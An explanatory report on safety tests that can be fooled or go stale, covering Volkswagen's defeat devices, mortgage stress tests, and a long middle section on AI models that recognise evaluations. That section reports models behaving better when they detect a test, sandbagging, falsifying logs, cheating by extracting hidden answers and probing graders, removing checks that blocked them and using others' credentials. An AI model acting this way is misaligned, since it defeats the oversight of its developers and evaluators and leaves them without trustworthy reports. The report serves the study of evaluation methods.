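The measurements that exposed Volkswagen came from outside government. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, had been finding high emissions from cars in Europe. Its director, Drew Kodjak, said in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* that his team suspected that European tests were flimsier than American ones. For comparison, the ICCT paid West Virginia University to test European diesels sold in the United States. The university had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received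 about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the university's findings. The team fitted three cars with a portable emissions measurement system, which analyses exhaust gas as the car drives. They drove each car on five routes in California: a motorway, three city centres and a mountain road. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, also tested two of the cars on rollers in its laboratory.

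| Car | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the US limit | NOx on the FTP-75 cycle in CARB's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 | about 0.5 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 | about 0.4 |
| BMW | 1 or less, but about 10 on the mountain road | not tested |

The team could rule out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and none had been driven far enough for its catalysts to wear out. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have made them easier to pass than the laboratory test, which began with a cold one. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the limit. But it met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so its hardware could evidently control NOx, at least in easy conditions.

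Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating and limited their conclusions to these three cars. Hills, traffic and driving style all change a car's emissions, and even the BMW's were high in the mountains. A regulator could not have proved that Volkswagen cheated from these numbers alone, but it could reasonably demand an explanation for a car that emitted 35 times the limit on the road and half the limit in the laboratory.

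### From a measurement to an admission

ICCT took the results to CARB and the EPA. CARB then continued the investigation, according to slides from West Virginia University (2019). It tested more cars itself and, together with the EPA, asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For over 18 months, the company's staff replied with data and presentations in which they blamed innocent mechanical problems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

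Volkswagen also needed new certificates from the regulators to sell its 2016 diesels, because each certificate covered a single model year. The EPA wrote in its notice of violation that Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device only once it was clear that the regulators would not approve the 2016 cars without an adequate explanation of the high readings. CARB (2015) dates the admission to 3 September. The EPA issued the notice on 18 September, alleging that four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 had software for evading its standards.

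The yearly certificate worked as an update trigger, and the EPA had the stop authority to withhold it. It is hard to tell from one episode how much the persistent questions contributed. The EPA would have found it difficult to defend withholding approval without a precise discrepancy that Volkswagen couldn't explain, but the company could probably have kept offering explanations if its sales hadn't been threatened.

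Soon after the notice, CARB told all carmakers that it would use enhanced tests on diesels. It screened a larger-engined Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with tests that went beyond the standard cycles. According to the Congressional Research Service, the EPA issued a second notice on 2 November, about six weeks after the first, alleging that Volkswagen's 3.0-litre engines also had defeat devices, which raised NOx to nine times the standard. Standard tests had missed these devices, although by the time of the enhanced tests the regulators also knew what to look for.

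Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017. Its criminal and civil settlements with the US government totalled about $20 billion, or about $34,000 per car. Much of that was for dealing with the cars already on the road and the environmental damage. The company also had to start testing its cars with the type of portable equipment that had revealed the cheating.

### Europe already had the readings

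By 2011, European researchers had published evidence that cars emitted high levels of NOx on the road. In October 2014, ICCT (2014) compiled measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, covering more than 140 hours of driving. Nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data took part in the European Commission's working group on a road test for the EU. So officials and industry were discussing the problem a year before the American notice, and carmakers kept selling the cars.

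After the scandal broke, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Many makers did not deny that their software reduced the emissions controls, but said the law allowed it because EU rules, like American ones, had an exemption for protecting the engine. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exemption in December 2020, when it ruled that preventing wear or clogging of the engine does not justify a defeat device.

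European officials also had less leverage. Approval from one national authority allowed a car to be sold throughout the EU and did not need renewing every year, and other countries could not simply withdraw it. A maker could choose which authority to approach, much as makers of medical implants could choose among notified bodies. The makers' legal defence was also at least arguable in Europe, whereas Volkswagen's American software had no plausible purpose except to pass the test.

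The Climate and Clean Air Coalition, summarising a study in *Nature*, reports that diesel cars and other light vehicles emitted on average 2.3 times their NOx limits in real driving. The study attributes 11,400 deaths in the EU in 2015 to diesel NOx above the certified limits, including NOx from lorries and buses. Most of the vehicles responsible were not Volkswagens with the American software, and not all of the excess came from defeat devices. The estimate compares real emissions with what they would have been if every vehicle had met its limit on the road, so it measures the harm from misleading passes. It does not show whether Europeans would have been better off with no emissions certificates.

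### Road tests and the margins they allow

The EU made a real-driving emissions test compulsory for new car models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A car with portable analysers drives for 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic. No two trips are identical, so software cannot recognise the test by comparing it with a stored speed profile. But the rules restrict the temperature, altitude and mix of roads, so a maker could still let emissions rise outside those conditions.

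Unpredictable tests are also harder to reproduce, so the EU let cars exceed the emissions limit by a set margin in the road test. The NOx limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams per kilometre, and at first a car could emit 2.1 times that in the road test, or 168 milligrams. The EU reduced the multiple to 1.43 for new models in January 2020 and to 1.1 in September 2023, and each reduction applied to all new cars a year later. Officials justified the margin by the measurement error of portable equipment and, in the first stage, by carmakers' need for time to adapt.

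Paris, Brussels and Madrid argued in court that the margins amounted to a higher limit. They won in 2018 but lost on appeal in 2022, when the Court of Justice held that they were not entitled to bring the case. The later cut to 1.1 lends their complaint some support. Unless the analysers improved greatly in six years, most of the original margin was not needed to cover measurement error.

A maker could still submit a clean car for approval and sell a dirtier one, so the EU also requires makers and national authorities to test cars already in use. Accredited outsiders may test them too. They seldom have access to a car's code, so ICCT's *VW defeat devices* web page offers them a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emission controls by testing the whole vehicle. Since September 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine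 makers up to €30,000 per car, even if a national authority is reluctant to act against a local manufacturer.

Roadside sensors in European cities have recorded much lower NOx emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier ones. The test probably explains much of the drop, but carmakers also had reason to fear prosecution, and the two effects are hard to separate.

The court cases have lasted longer than the cars were on sale. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sent two to prison and gave the other two suspended sentences. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, chief executive at the time of the scandal, opened in September 2024 but soon stopped because of his health. He denies wrongdoing. In October 2025 the High Court in London began hearing claims by car owners that Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault,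 Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën also used defeat devices. The companies deny this.

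## Safety tests of AI models that can tell they are being tested

Volkswagen's engine software recognised an emissions test because someone had stored the speed profiles of the official tests in it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have acquired a similar ability to recognise tests without anyone programming it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a pass is poor evidence of how it will behave with customers. This ability is also harder to investigate than Volkswagen's software, because a model contains no list of stored profiles that investigators could extract and read.

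### What developers test before release

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, usually publish a "system card" with a new model that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) covers, among other things, the model's hacking skills, its conduct, and tests relating to the company's own safety rules. Such tests mostly examine what a model can do, whether people can defeat its safeguards, and how it behaves when it could misbehave.

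A capability test sets the model a hard task and measures how far it gets. For Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026), Anthropic had experts use the model on research problems related to biological threats. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, though graders have so far given no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the next danger threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have changed it. Success at a task shows that a model can do it, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have prompted the model badly or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

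People test safeguards by attacking them. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, tried 15 attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives success rates from 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% against a model from Nvidia. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if every attack fails, more skilled attackers might still find one.

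A conduct test puts a model in an invented situation that tempts it to misbehave, such as by falsifying a log whose true readings would bring a penalty. These tests can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but they cannot easily show how often it will. When OpenAI and Anthropic tried such tests on each other's models, OpenAI warned that the results were not "directly representative of real-world misbehavior". Evaluation awareness undermines conduct tests more than other tests, because they are meant to find out what a model does when it thinks the situation is real.

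### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. Two of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The team collected 746 transcripts of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical need or to measure performance, and the transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. The main result is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen one from real use, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model tested from each of the three closed developers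 did best in its family, though those developers have since released newer ones.

These figures probably overstate how often models notice tests without prompting, because the researchers asked them outright. Writing style may also account for some of the score. In a side experiment, all six models tested rated transcripts written by Anthropic's Claude as more like real use than those written by other models, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The study did not examine whether models act on what they recognise. The ability is not confined to American models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

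Evaluation awareness seems to grow during ordinary training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, follows up a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. It examines OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever scores well. The stretch of training examined came before any safety training and contained no conduct tests. At its start, o3 wrote in 2% of conduct tests that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. By the end, it did so in 20.6%. The model also wrote more about graders and oversight generally, even on tasks where its reasoning had not become longer.

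*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) made a cleaner comparison, between two published versions of the open model OLMo 3 that had the same training data and differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version mentioned being tested about twice as often. A likely explanation, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya also suggest, is that working out what a grader rewards helps a model score well on almost any task. If so, developers cannot remove the habit just by leaving safety tests out of the training.

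Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also describes stated awareness of being tested as significantly higher than in earlier models. The card for Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, adds that awareness is "not always verbalized", so people who only read the model's text will miss some of it. For Mythos 5.2, the company therefore used tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that treating the situation as a test had shaped something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

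### What models do differently under test

As cheema points out, a figure of 43% doesn't show whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The simplest way to find out is to tell the model it is being tested and see how its behavior changes.

The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how two of Anthropic's models behaved on a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line added at the start said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test could understate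 its cheating about fivefold.

Other experiments have found similar effects. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes an experiment by Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues on ten models, mostly older or smaller ones. When a cue suggested that someone might monitor the answer, the models followed a rule more often, by 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. Bharadwaj and Kirk also cite work by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that open models' stated awareness of being tested makes them look safer than they are.

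OpenAI found the reverse when its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar moments of real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 23% in real use. Their success depended on what they guessed the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of runs. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which called for the opposite response, it succeeded in only 22.8%. The matching of test and real cases was approximate, as Hsu and Arnesen say.

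Evaluators cannot discount every good result by a fixed amount. Later training can make the evidence even harder to interpret. In the test with the tempting log, o3 falsified the readings in 95.2% of runs before safety training and 0.7% after, while the rate of written reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

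### A score that depends on how cheating is counted

A model can also cheat on a test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June 2026 when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In one task the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another it planted code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden checks. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the time horizon it measured depended on how it counted those attempts.

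| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If a law required extra precautions for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but covered under the other two. None of the three methods is obviously right. A model that cheats has not done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, and finding the hidden answer is a skill that matters for safety.

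METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI progress. It was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since a developer that catches this would probably catch worse behavior. METR says it could become more concerned if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

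A low cheating rate could therefore mean either that a model is honest or that it recognised the test scenarios. Gray Swan has published cheating rates for 25 scenarios, which according to UA.News range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's rate is plainly bad, but peralice's experiment shows why it would be worth checking which explanation accounts for Astra's low rate.

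### What a run of clean tests can prove

Suppose that none of these problems arises and a model simply passes every test. How safe is it? Let p be the true probability of failure on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

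After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and a single failure among them would raise it to about 1.6 in 10,000. (The exact form of this calculation gave the 26% figure for a certifier of medical devices that catches ten bad products in a row.) Even 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a popular product, because a model that handled ten million conversations a day would fail in a thousand of them.

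The trials also have to be independent. A tester who runs 300 scenarios a hundred times each has 30,000 results, but the repetitions won't reveal failures in types of situations that none of the 300 includes.

Evaluation awareness weakens the bound. Suppose that the model recognises a share a of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails in the rest at the same rate p as in real use. Failures then appear in testing at the rate (1 − a)p, so n tests without a failure show only that p is below 3/[n(1 − a)].

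| Clean trials | Bound if the model never recognises a test | Bound if it recognises 80% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If the model recognises every test, no number of trials gives any bound. In practice nobody knows precisely how often the model recognises tests, so a tester cannot settle the matter by running five times as many trials.

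Hostile users cause a different problem, because they do not pick their requests at random. Someone who tries thousands of phrasings and finds one that defeats the safeguards can reuse it and post it online. The failure rate may then be close to 100% for people who know the trick, even if ordinary users see only one failure in 10,000 requests. Finding such a phrasing may not take long. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites earlier work in which trivial changes to the format of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

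### Certifying against a fixed failure rate

Levy and Perl propose a certificate built on statistics of this kind. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which that limit applies. The developer must then show that the system stays below the limit in those conditions. Any material change to the system or its use triggers a new test against the same limit. This would address thezvi's complaint about Mythos 5.2, since everyone would know in advance what result counts as a fail. It would also stop engineers from deciding alone how much danger the public should accept.

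The test works as follows for a system that classifies images:

1. Take an image that the system classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies, with added noise or glare for example.
2. Record how much confidence the system gives to the most likely wrong answer for each copy.
3. Fit a bell curve to those values, after a mathematical transformation if necessary, and read off the probability that a copy would push the wrong answer over the line.
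4. Repeat for a random sample of images, average the results and add a safety margin for sampling error.

The method estimates rare failures from the shape of a curve, so it can give a figure for failures that never appeared in the sample. But a sample provides the least information about the extreme end of the curve. Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic braking system that may fail no more than once in a billion hours, a limit they borrow from aviation. They support the method with a trial on a language model in which its estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points. An error of that size is acceptable for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times larger than one in a billion.

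The safety margin in the last step is also impractical for a limit of one in a billion. Levy and Perl say that a developer can work out the sample size in advance with a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality. They do not give the result for one in a billion at 99% confidence, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The braking example describes a procedure but includes no measurements from a real system, so it does not show that a product could pass. The scheme looks much more useful for a limit of 1 in 100, where the same formula requires only about 23,000 images.

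Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks, and that it lapses if conditions move outside the agreed range. The formal guarantee also requires test results to fit a bell curve, and results for language models often did not when the testers changed random letters in a sentence. An authority could describe the conditions in which a brake must work, but it would struggle to list everything that people might ask a chatbot to do. The proposal suits narrow systems that cannot notice a test, and is a poor match for frontier models.

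### Proofs that an answer will not change

Researchers also use the word "certified" for a mathematical guarantee about a single input. An attacker can sometimes make an image classifier mistake one object for another by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. One way to guarantee that this cannot happen, called randomised smoothing, is to add random noise to the image many times and take the most common answer. If that answer wins clearly, a small change to the original cannot overturn it. The guaranteed distance is

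r = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(B)]

where σ is the strength of the noise, A is a cautious low estimate of how often the leading answer wins, B is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, A = 0.9 and B = 0.1, r is about 0.64. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that allows an attacker to change every colour value by roughly 1% of its range without changing the answer.

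In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) accept the mathematics but dispute what people conclude from it. A certificate guarantees that a system's answer will stay the same for similar inputs, even if that answer is wrong. An attacker who alters an image before it reaches the system may therefore get a certificate for the altered version. In their extreme example, a classifier that gives the same answer to everything would have all its answers certified. The guarantee also covers only changes measured by one kind of distance, so a certificate against small pixel changes is unlikely to cover a rotated image. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns where it is pointless to search for a successful attack.

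Cullen and colleagues worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other precautions, leaving more "security theater" than security. A partial defence is still better than none when the system's owner knows that the original image is genuine and the answer correct, but Cullen and colleagues respond that the label itself makes users complacent. They don't measure this effect, so how much harm the label does is unknown. Their technical point, that a valid proof about one property can be attached to an unsafe answer, holds regardless of the amount of harm.

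### What adversarial testing requires

Testers need more access to frontier models to test them better. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the finished model, a "railfree" version without safeguards, and the model's unedited written reasoning. Testers can use a version without safeguards to measure dangerous skills that the public version would refuse to show. This also gives a more cautious estimate of the risk, because someone may later find a way round the safeguards. Removing them does little about evaluation awareness, since the model can still recognise a test and hold back.

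Keeping a test secret prevents a developer from training a model to pass it, one of the abuses that worried Manheim and colleagues. Secrecy helps less against a model that recognises tests in general. Infobae reports that OpenAI says its stronger models notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, made-up data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a reaction, all of which can also appear in a secret test.

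Testers should also report how hard they tried and how skilled they were. "Nobody broke the safeguards" could describe an afternoon's work by beginners or three months' work by experts, and the experts' result should give a reader much more confidence in the model. AI systems can now supply some of the effort. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures, and they have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. Such searches are good at proving that a fault exists. If a search finds nothing, knowing how much effort went into it makes the result easier to interpret, but the model may still have recognised that it was being tested.

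Evaluators with access to a model's internal workings can address evaluation awareness more directly. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers located the internal signals associated with being tested, strengthened or suppressed them, and found that the model's safety-related behaviour changed. An evaluator could run the same test with and without the signal suppressed and compare the results to get the measure of effect that cheema wants from Anthropic. The comparison depends on having found the right signal, and suppressing it may affect the model in other ways. Outsiders who can only send the model questions cannot make this comparison.

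Developers can also have a new model continue real conversations from past use and look for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models suspected a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use. The paper focuses on kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between models. In 8 of 11 comparisons, the simulation predicted the new rate better than assuming that the old model's rate would continue. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because chance alone would produce a result at least as good about one time in nine. The method also depends on users' conversations, which developers have but outside evaluators usually don't, and it is weakest for uses that nobody has tried yet.

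In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to see model internals, training processes, and records of how the company uses its computing power and makes decisions, and to interview staff. Some of this could happen on the company's premises, and the most sensitive material could be limited to part of the audit team. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even at the highest level, a model might behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it.

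Testing whether auditors can catch hidden faults requires planting one. In a 2025 trial, Marks and co-authors trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth could only query the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data. The trial shows that auditors can find a fault of this kind, but one model and four teams are too few to give a reliable false-pass rate or to prove that access explains the different results. Another trial could test whether auditors can handle evaluation awareness, by planting a fault that appears only when the model detects no signs of testing. If auditors caught many such faults and cleared most of the sound models included in the trial, that would be better evidence for their methods than argument alone.

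All this work can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when one is no longer met. Incidents can also force a review. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' conduct as "low" rather than "very low" because of greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and refers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the explanation. A test can also stop working even if nobody changes it, because newer models may recognise it. OpenAI reports that a simulated setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

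## A mortgage stress test left unchanged and a car crash test that is revised

A safety test can go out of date even when nobody is trying to beat it. From 2002 to 2008 an American regulator checked every quarter whether the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could survive a housing slump, using equations fitted to loans made between 1979 and 1997. Both companies passed every time, and in September 2008 the government took them over because they were insolvent. Europe's main crash-test programme instead revises its tests on a schedule. It gave the Fiat Punto five stars in 2005 and none when it retested the car in 2017.

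### Ten bad years on paper

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them for a fee. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. Such companies need capital, meaning money of their own that can absorb losses before their creditors lose anything. In 1992 Congress set a minimum capital requirement, which for guarantees was 0.45% of the loans covered. It also created a regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to design a second requirement based on a stress test.

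Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, describe how the test worked:

1. OFHEO fitted statistical models to past loans. These gave the chance that a borrower would default or repay early, based on facts such as the loan's age and its size relative to the value of the house.
2. It adjusted the models to reflect the worst regional losses it had identified, on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984.
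3. Every quarter it ran the companies' current loans through the models for ten imaginary years. House prices followed the path they had taken in the south-central states from 1984 to 1993. Interest rates rose sharply in one version and fell sharply in the other.
4. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive the worse version, plus 30% to cover management and operational failures.

OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the rule, and experts admired it. In a 2002 paper for Fannie Mae's series, the economists Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

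The last results date from 30 June 2008, ten weeks before the takeover. Fannie Mae had $19.3 billion more capital than the stress test required and Freddie Mac had $22.8 billion more, according to the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which replaced OFHEO that summer. Freddie Mac's requirement had fallen by about $6 billion since March. After the takeover, the agency's director, James Lockhart, used a discretionary power to reclassify both companies as undercapitalised as of 30 June. American Banker's *FHFA Suspends Capital Classifications For Fannie, Freddie* reports that he had insisted in the preceding months that they were well capitalised. The rescue cost the US Treasury $187.5 billion.

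It is hard to know how much false confidence the passes created. Investors already expected the government to back the two companies' debt, so many would probably have lent to them without a stress test.

### What the old equations missed

OFHEO never fitted its models to newer loans. To find out how much this mattered, Frame and colleagues applied the published equations to a large commercial database of mortgages. They used actual house prices and interest rates, so any error had to come from the model, not a poor economic forecast. For both 2007 and 2008, the model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The true figure was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

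The researchers then re-estimated the same equations every quarter, using only the previous seven years of data, which a regulator could have obtained at the time. This cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. One reason is that small deposits had become riskier. In the data from before 2000, a borrower who had borrowed more than 90% of the house's price was about four times as likely to default as one who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the first borrower was 16 times as likely to default.

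Adding new variables, especially local unemployment and county house prices, improved the forecasts further. Credit scores and a marker for loans with little proof of income made no significant difference, although lenders had come to rely on credit scores and had relaxed their standards for proof of income.

### Old parameters and a mild slump

The stress test used OFHEO's hypothetical slump, in which house prices fell by 11% from peak to trough, whereas the real fall was almost 18%. Frame and colleagues reran the test with both price paths. The table gives the date when projected losses first exceeded the legal minimum of 0.45%.

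| Model | With OFHEO's price path | With the price path that followed 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | Second half of 2006 |

Either newer data or a harsher slump alone would have brought the warning forward by nine months. With both and the extra variables, it would have come about two years before the takeover. Re-estimating the model also raised the projected losses in the quarter of the takeover. Under OFHEO's own price path, they rose from 0.51% of the loans to 1.7%, and to 3.7% with the extra variables.

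These figures cover only defaults on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business, so they don't reproduce the full capital requirement.

OFHEO deserves more blame for keeping the old parameters than for choosing a mild slump. Re-estimating the parameters needed only data that already existed, but the harsher price path comes from hindsight, since the national fall in prices had no precedent in the records. Frame and colleagues add that a scenario extreme enough to ensure the companies never failed might cost more than it was worth. They do criticise OFHEO's path for having prices rise by 2% over the first ten quarters before falling, because new loans are at growing risk of default in those years.

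### Loans that nobody had made yet

Even the best version of the test gave no warning before 2006. Taken literally, its results mean the companies could have survived the same slump two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible.

OFHEO tested only the loans already on the companies' books. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have counted them. In 2002, Congress's audit office had advised against including future loans because OFHEO would have had to guess how many the companies would take on and how risky they would be.

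Newer data could not have fixed this fault, because the rule covered the wrong set of loans. Projected losses would still have stayed low for years and then risen steeply. OFHEO would have had to demand much more capital just as the housing market began to decline. The companies might have responded by backing fewer mortgages, which could have deepened the crisis.

### Why the formula stayed the same

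The 1992 law required OFHEO to publish the test, invite comments on it and describe it precisely enough for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO published every equation and parameter, partly so that the companies could work out in advance how much capital they would need. A material change to the models would therefore have required another cumbersome round of rule-making. The law still allowed changes, and OFHEO issued technical amendments in December 2006.

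OFHEO also had political reasons to leave the rule alone. Congress set its budget every year, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget barred it from spending the money until its director was replaced. Lockhart, who later ran OFHEO, asked Congress in three successive reports for more power over the companies' capital, according to FHFA's *Annual Report to Congress 2008*. Congress granted that power only in July 2008, when the two companies legally held or guaranteed mortgages worth over 90 times their shareholders' equity.

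Frame and colleagues think the published formula would also have let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take risks that it captured poorly, but they don't measure whether this happened. Their data suggest that such risk-taking was not the main cause of the failure. If the companies had taken on many borrowers with poor credit or undocumented incomes, adding those two variables should have noticeably improved the forecasts. Riskier types of loan outside the study show no late surge either. *Appointment of FHFA as Conservator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Lockhart, 2008) puts interest-only loans and "Alt-A" loans, which often lacked full documentation, at about 28% of Fannie Mae's new business in early 2007, compared with 26% in 2005.

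### The Federal Reserve faces the same choice

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has run yearly stress tests of large banks since the financial crisis. Banking groups sued the Fed for using the tests to set capital requirements without full public consultation. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish its models and scenarios for comment every year.

One governor, Michael Barr, voted against the proposal. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expects the test to become "an ossified exercise" that gives "illusory comfort". He predicts that banks will object to every assumption that raises their capital requirements but not to those that are too lenient, so their comments will push only toward an easier test. Banks may also buy assets whose risks the published models underestimate, or make their balance sheets look safer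 for the test. He had already pointed to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a precedent, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*.

Barr calculated that proposed changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have made the banks look about $115 billion better capitalised in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Federal Reserve expected a change to its model of bank revenue to offset most of this, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

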